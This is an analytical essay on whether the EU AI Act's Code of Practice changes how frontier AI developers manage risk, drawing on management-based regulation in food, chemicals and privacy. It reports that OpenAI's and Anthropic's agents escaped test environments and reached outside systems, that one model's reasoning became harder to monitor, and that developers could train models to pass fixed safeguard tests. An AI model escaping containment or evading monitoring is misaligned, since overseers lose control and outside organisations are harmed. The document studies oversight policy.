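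In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators days after the Mythos 5.1 decision. She argues that good faith, commercial judgement, outside pressure or a mixture of them could explain either choice. Most of the evidence from 2026 has the same limitation, because the public can see that a company became more or less open but not why.

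### Evidence the public can't see

The documents that would show whether developers have changed how they manage risk are mostly confidential. CSET regretted in 2025 that signatories would have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only in limited circumstances. System cards provide some of the missing information, but Zhu's study excluded them, and there seems to be no equally careful comparison of system cards from before and after August 2025.

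Martino Lena's examples from the GPT-6 Astra system card show what the public can learn from such documents. When Astra refused a request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious because it makes the model look more dangerous. OpenAI also disclosed in the card that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment, and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability.

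The second decision is the kind that the Code should affect. The Model Report should give OpenAI's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, and the company's records should show who objected. If the safety margin required by the Code led to tighter limits on Astra, those documents would show that too, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that nothing changed.

Companies could publish an example of the EU rules changing how they manage risk if they had a good one. OpenAI says in its 31 July statement that it has strengthened its approach in line with the EU framework. But it stresses practices it has followed "for years", such as testing models before release and bringing in outside experts, and it doesn't name a release it delayed or a test it added because of the AI Act. Anthropic presented its compliance framework as a response to California's law. No current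 or former employee of either company appears to have publicly described how EU compliance work affected a decision.

### The summer of 2026 as a test

OpenAI and Anthropic both had frameworks in force when their agents broke out of test environments and reached other organisations' systems. One of the companies had failed to isolate a test from the internet, although it could describe its framework's tiers and safeguards in detail. These incidents count against the frameworks, since preventing loss of control is one of their main purposes. They don't show that the frameworks were useless, because nobody knows how many other failures the frameworks prevented.

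The two companies then paused some training and evaluations. The pauses belong in the middle column of the first table because a pause delays a developer's work and affects what its researchers can do. The companies appear to have presented the pauses as responses to the incidents and the weaknesses they exposed, and neither seems to have credited the AI Act.

The EU obligations could still have played a part. The Code prohibits signatories from continuing to develop a model whose risks they consider unacceptable, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers that August. A company lawyer could have cited both facts to argue for a pause. But the timing doesn't prove that the obligations had an effect, because the incidents, the publicity and the start of enforcement came within weeks of one another.

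The companies' voluntary policies are even less likely to have required the pauses. The Index had found shortly before that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. The staff who run those policies may still have recommended the pauses.

The companies most likely acted because of the incidents and because public exposure made it harder to continue as before. Seeing an agent escape would give an engineer enough reason to delay the next test, even without a regulation. This explanation is inferred from the circumstances, and neither company has confirmed it.

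Signatories must be able to show the AI Office their key decisions on systemic risk, so it could ask for the records behind each pause and check whether the company's framework helped to shape the decision. It probably did if the records show that the company compared the model's risks with its acceptance criteria, and probably didn't if they cover only the press and the victims. The decisions to resume may be more informative. A company that set conditions for restarting and waited until tests showed it had met them would be managing risk, whereas one that restarted on a date fixed in advance might only have been waiting for attention to fade.

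### Do the duties help safety staff or distract them?

Supporters of legal duties can point to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which concludes from the Index that the system of voluntary promises had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. A legal duty with a deadline and a named owner doesn't depend on whether the chief executive still cares about it, and it leaves a record that a new safety team, a board or an official can use years later.

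Companies can revise their frameworks between models, and Zhu's study shows how often such revisions weaken commitments. CSET is therefore too optimistic when it adds that having to set criteria before they know a model's results stops companies from adjusting their tolerance to suit a launch. The AI Office does at least see each revision.

The records may also be valuable even if they don't change any decisions at first, because lawmakers can later use them to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for California's law, under which companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence while the government checks their claims. The argument applies to the EU as well, although confidential reports help only the officials who are allowed to read them.

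The opposing view is that compliance takes researchers away from more useful work. Few researchers can judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and if they spend weeks on changelogs, six-monthly updates and replies to officials, they have less time to test the next model. Martino Lena's criticism strengthens this objection. She argues that a provider can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little, in which case the public would gain almost nothing from the time researchers spend on compliance.

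The only detailed estimate of compliance costs dates from 2023, when The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* put them at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The percentage falls as models get larger.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | About €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | About €1.0 million | 0.42% |
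| 10^26 | €1,993 million | About €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The estimate covers internal and external evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system. It assumes that a 10^24 FLOP model needs five extra staff, three in operations or law and two researchers who test models, for three months. For a 10^26 FLOP model, the period rises to a little over five months.

These cost estimates predate the Code and are based on the European Parliament's stricter draft of the Act. They don't separately count stronger security, incident reports or repeated updates to a Model Report. The Future Society also used them to argue for tighter rules. The true cost could easily be several times higher. But even ten times the estimate would be less than 1% of the investment in the largest model, so cost is a weak objection to the rules for frontier developers.

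The objection about staffing is stronger. On the same assumptions, each of the largest models would take a technical researcher about 11 months. A company that released four a year would need three and a half full-time researchers. That is few for a company with thousands of employees, but it could be a third of a ten-person team that tests for cyber risks.

Much of the time spent on compliance would go into evaluations, which are the purpose of that work. Lawyers and technical writers can do most of the rest, provided that researchers check the result. Whether paperwork crowds out testing therefore depends largely on whether the company hires enough people for both. No developer seems to have published how many staff work on EU compliance or what they did before. A company could check by comparing the hours its evaluators spent on testing and on paperwork in the year before it signed the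 Code with those in the year after.

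## When do legally required internal controls work in other industries?

American food plants and chemical factories have worked under rules like the Code's since the 1990s. These rules require a company to study and control its own risks, but mostly let it choose how. Researchers have measured some of the effects, which are usually positive but modest and seem to depend heavily on whether anyone checks that companies comply.

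### Management-based regulation

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer call rules that require internal controls "management-based regulation" in their 2003 paper of that name. They contrast these rules with technology-based rules, which prescribe equipment or methods, and performance-based rules, which set a result such as a limit on emissions. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage. The company must look for hazards, decide how to deal with them and check its own work.

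One example is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a food safety system that the US Department of Agriculture imposed on meat and poultry plants in 1996. A plant must identify what could contaminate the food at each stage and find the points where it can control those hazards. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and records what it does when something goes wrong. The plant doesn't need the government's approval for this plan, but inspectors can read it and penalise the plant if the plan is inadequate.

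Most of the Code's Safety and Security chapter has the same form. Signatories write their own frameworks and, like meat plants, don't need the regulator's approval for them. The appendix of security measures is closer to a technology-based rule. The chapter contains no real performance standard, because it sets no maximum level of risk.

Coglianese and Lazer think management-based rules suit problems where the government can't easily measure the harm and where companies differ too much, or change too fast, for one technical rule to work. Frontier AI meets both conditions. There are few companies, but the technology changes so fast that a safeguard prescribed by an official might be obsolete within months.

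### Why a company might avoid looking for risks

A company that knows its own risks best may also have reasons to ignore them. Coglianese and Lazer model its choice in two stages. Planning costs C, and carrying out the plan brings a payoff M, which may be negative and which the company learns only after it has planned. P1 is the expected penalty for not planning, and P2 the expected penalty for planning but not following through. In simplified form, the company plans if

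E(M) − C > −P1

where E(M) is the payoff it expects beforehand. Once it has a plan, it carries it out if

M > −P2

Sometimes the law only has to make companies plan. Massachusetts, for example, required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but not to follow them. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because some of these saved money. Coglianese and Lazer suspect that more often neither the planning nor the safeguards would pay for themselves, so the regulator has to enforce both.

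They also show how enforcement can backfire. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover savings of $1 million, so the expected benefit of planning, E(M), is $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a hazard that the regulator will force the company to fix for $2 million, E(M) falls to minus $100,000. The company is then better off not planning unless the penalty for failing to plan is large enough. A developer is in the same position when a thorough test might reveal a capability that would delay a release. This is a good reason for the Code to set standards for the tests as well as for what a company does with the results.

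The size of P2 depends on the chance of detection as well as the fine. Suppose adding a missing safeguard to Alder would delay its release and cost the developer €200 million, and the likely fine for releasing it without the safeguard is €500 million. A developer that considered only these two sums would add the safeguard only if it thought the chance of detection was above 40%.

### Results in food and chemicals

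Safety improved in all three fields that Coglianese and Lazer examined, but each improvement has other possible explanations.

| Field | What improved | Why the rules may not deserve all the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Meat and poultry | Salmonella fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product | The USDA also set performance standards for Salmonella and tested for it |
| Chemical accidents | The industry's damage claims fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997 | The two main federal rules date from 1992 and 1996 |
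| Toxic chemicals in Massachusetts | Use fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999, and emissions by 87% | Many New England states had better-than-average falls in emissions, even without comparable programmes |

The food improved even though many plans were poor. In 2000 and 2001, the USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, 42 of which had incomplete hazard analyses. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates seafood, inspected fish processors only once a year and looked at one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so inspectors could check only the paperwork. Three years after the seafood rules took effect, most processors' plans still didn't comply.

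Such before-and-after figures can't show what would have happened without the rules. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, made a better comparison, between the 14 states that adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s and the states that didn't. She used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, all of which reported their releases to the same federal inventory. Releases fell more at plants under planning laws, and these plants were also more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source. Her work is usually cited as finding an extra fall of roughly 30%, with the effect fading after about six years.

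Two related papers find a smaller or less consistent effect. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* covers nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years and finds that state pollution-prevention programmes lowered releases by 11% to 15%. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* puts the reduction at 24% in states that adopted programmes early and only 5% in those that adopted them late.

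One plausible explanation for the fading is that companies run out of the cheap improvements that planning helps them find. For example, a factory may discover in its first year that it can replace a toxic solvent at no extra cost, but it can't repeat that improvement. AI developers may be able to keep finding improvements for longer, because each new model brings new risks. Another problem is that plants report their own releases, so a fall could partly reflect less complete reporting. The second paper notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figure, depending on whether regulators can verify it.

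### Why inspection matters

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the government that they would police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions.

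These findings are compatible because frequent inspection differs from the threat of a penalty. A manager who volunteers to audit a plant may believe in the audit, and regular inspections keep it a priority, whereas one who agrees to an audit to escape a penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed.

Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, which gives less reason to hope that the Code will reform the least careful developers. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

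Reviews of the wider research are similarly cautious. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, find that such strategies can produce real improvements, but not large or reliable enough to make them the "mainstay" of environmental protection. Bennear and Coglianese, in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, describe the gains from flexible rules as marginal and sometimes only potential.

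### The case that controls are mostly for show

The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave the best-known account of how internal controls can fail. She studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which signalled that they took the law seriously. These structures could exist for years without changing whom employers hired or promoted.

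Edelman's most worrying finding is that judges increasingly deferred to companies' compliance structures. She and several colleagues identified this trend by analysing about a thousand federal discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. A judge might treat the existence of a grievance procedure as evidence of fairness without asking whether it worked. This gradually let companies' own ideas of compliance shape what the law required of them.

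The EU scheme could have the same problem. Measure 8.1 presumes that companies comply with it if they make the suggested appointments. This saves officials time, but it could lead the AI Office to count risk officers instead of checking whether any of them has ever changed a release.

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), by the law professor Kimberly Krawiec, found little evidence that corporate compliance programmes reduced misconduct. American law often treats companies more leniently if they have such programmes. Courts and prosecutors can't easily tell a good programme from a bad one, so a company can get much of the benefit from a cheaper programme that only looks effective. Krawiec warned that the law could deter too little misconduct while companies spent heavily on paperwork. She also noted that lawyers and compliance consultants, who sell these programmes,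 have an interest in exaggerating the legal risk.

Later work suggests that some structures do more than others. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined the diversity policies of 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did little to bring more women and Black people into management. Making someone responsible for progress, for example through a dedicated post or a committee, did more and made the other measures work better. Edelman seems right that many programmes achieve little, but creating an official post can have an effect.

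*Compliance Management Systems* (2021) reviews research on the systematic, checklist-like processes that companies use to meet their legal duties. It also considers factors beyond the checklists, which seems sensible because a company that cares about safety is more likely both to adopt a good system and to behave well without one.

### Privacy officers in technology companies

Privacy officers are the closest precedent for the staff who handle EU compliance at AI developers. Both work in fast-moving technology companies, where they interpret broad legal duties and depend on engineers to carry them out.

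Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading privacy officers, first in the United States and later in several European countries, for their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). The American officers said vague law had made them more powerful. The Federal Trade Commission could act against "unfair or deceptive" practices without first writing detailed rules, so companies needed someone senior to predict what would upset customers and regulators. Privacy officers in the United States and Germany had more influence over business decisions than those in France and Spain, who focused more on formal legal requirements. German officers also had legal protection for their independence and support from employee representatives, so vague law can't be the only explanation.

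The officers in these interviews were leaders in their field describing their own work. Ari Waldman, another law professor, got a much less flattering account when he spoke to the engineers and designers who built the products and the lawyers who wrote the privacy notices. In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he reports that engineers often thought of privacy narrowly, as notice or data security, and that it barely affected their designs. In later work he applied Edelman's theory, arguing that privacy assessments and audit trails were becoming substitutes for privacy itself.

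Facebook's experience supports Waldman's argument. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required the company to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor check it every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the programme effective in the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users. The company agreed in 2019 to pay a $5 billion penalty.

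Both accounts can be true of the same company. A privacy officer may persuade the chief executive to adopt a strong policy while an engineer three levels below has never heard of it. Similarly, an AI developer's head of compliance could describe the company's framework accurately without knowing how its evaluators chose their tests. An official who wants to understand how the framework works should therefore interview an evaluator too.

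### How far the lessons apply to frontier AI

These studies suggest that internal controls work best when outsiders inspect them, the staff responsible have standing within their companies, someone can measure the results, and the rules leave room for judgment. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

Inspection should be easier in one respect, because the AI Office supervises so few companies. The 47 plants the USDA reviewed in depth were less than 1% of those it inspected, while the Office could examine the framework of every developer with a systemic-risk model each year. But USDA inspectors, who were continuously present at meat plants and could see whether staff followed the plan, weren't qualified to judge whether the plan was good. Officials in the agency's two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans. The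 AI Office has few specialists and no clear power to inspect a model developer's premises, so it could have the same problem even with far fewer companies.

The Office's preference for dialogue fits Short and Toffel's finding about threats, as long as the Office also inspects. Developers signed the Code voluntarily, but they already had legal duties and knew that fines were a year away, so it is hard to say whether signing counts as a promise made without an explicit threat.

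The lesson about standing also applies to AI developers, but technical knowledge matters more for them than in most compliance work. A respected lawyer can challenge a hiring policy without special training, but few people know enough to challenge a head of research about a biology evaluation. Safety evaluators often work alongside the researchers who build the models, so they may be less isolated than the privacy officers in Waldman's account. Their influence still depends on whether the company lets their results delay a release.

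Measuring outcomes is the hardest condition to meet. Bennear could compare thousands of plants that reported their releases every year. AI developers have no agreed equivalent measure, and the harms that matter most are rare. Suppose 30 frontier models are in use, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of five years without a disaster would be about 22%, rising to only 47% if the EU rules halved the risk. Neither a clean record nor a single disaster would therefore be strong evidence of whether the rules worked.

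Developers don't run a separate safety programme for Europe, so researchers can't compare the EU with a similar place that lacks the rules. Effectiveness is difficult to measure even within a single company. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, Soltes (2018) points out that managers struggle to assess what they get for the money they spend on compliance.

Chemical safety has the same difficulty with rare disasters, and food safety suggests a partial solution. The USDA tested meat for Salmonella rather than waiting for people to fall ill. The results were an imperfect measure of safety, but companies didn't produce them themselves. The AI Office could run a common set of attacks against each developer's safeguards every six months and record how many succeeded. Developers would eventually train their models to pass a fixed test, so the Office would have to keep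 changing it and keep some of the attacks secret.

The Code leaves developers plenty of room for judgment, which they need because nobody knows the best way to test the next model. But vague duties are risky. They helped the privacy officers in one set of studies and produced the empty structures Edelman describes in another. Coglianese and Lazer point out that if the rules are too vague, inspectors can't apply them consistently, and if they are too specific, companies lose the flexibility that made the approach attractive. Regulators have sometimes dealt with this by keeping the binding rule general and putting the details in non-binding guidance, as the Commission's October 2026 report does for the allocation of responsibility. Officials would then have to accept good reasons for departing from the guidance, and refuse to accept a completed checklist as proof that the controls work.
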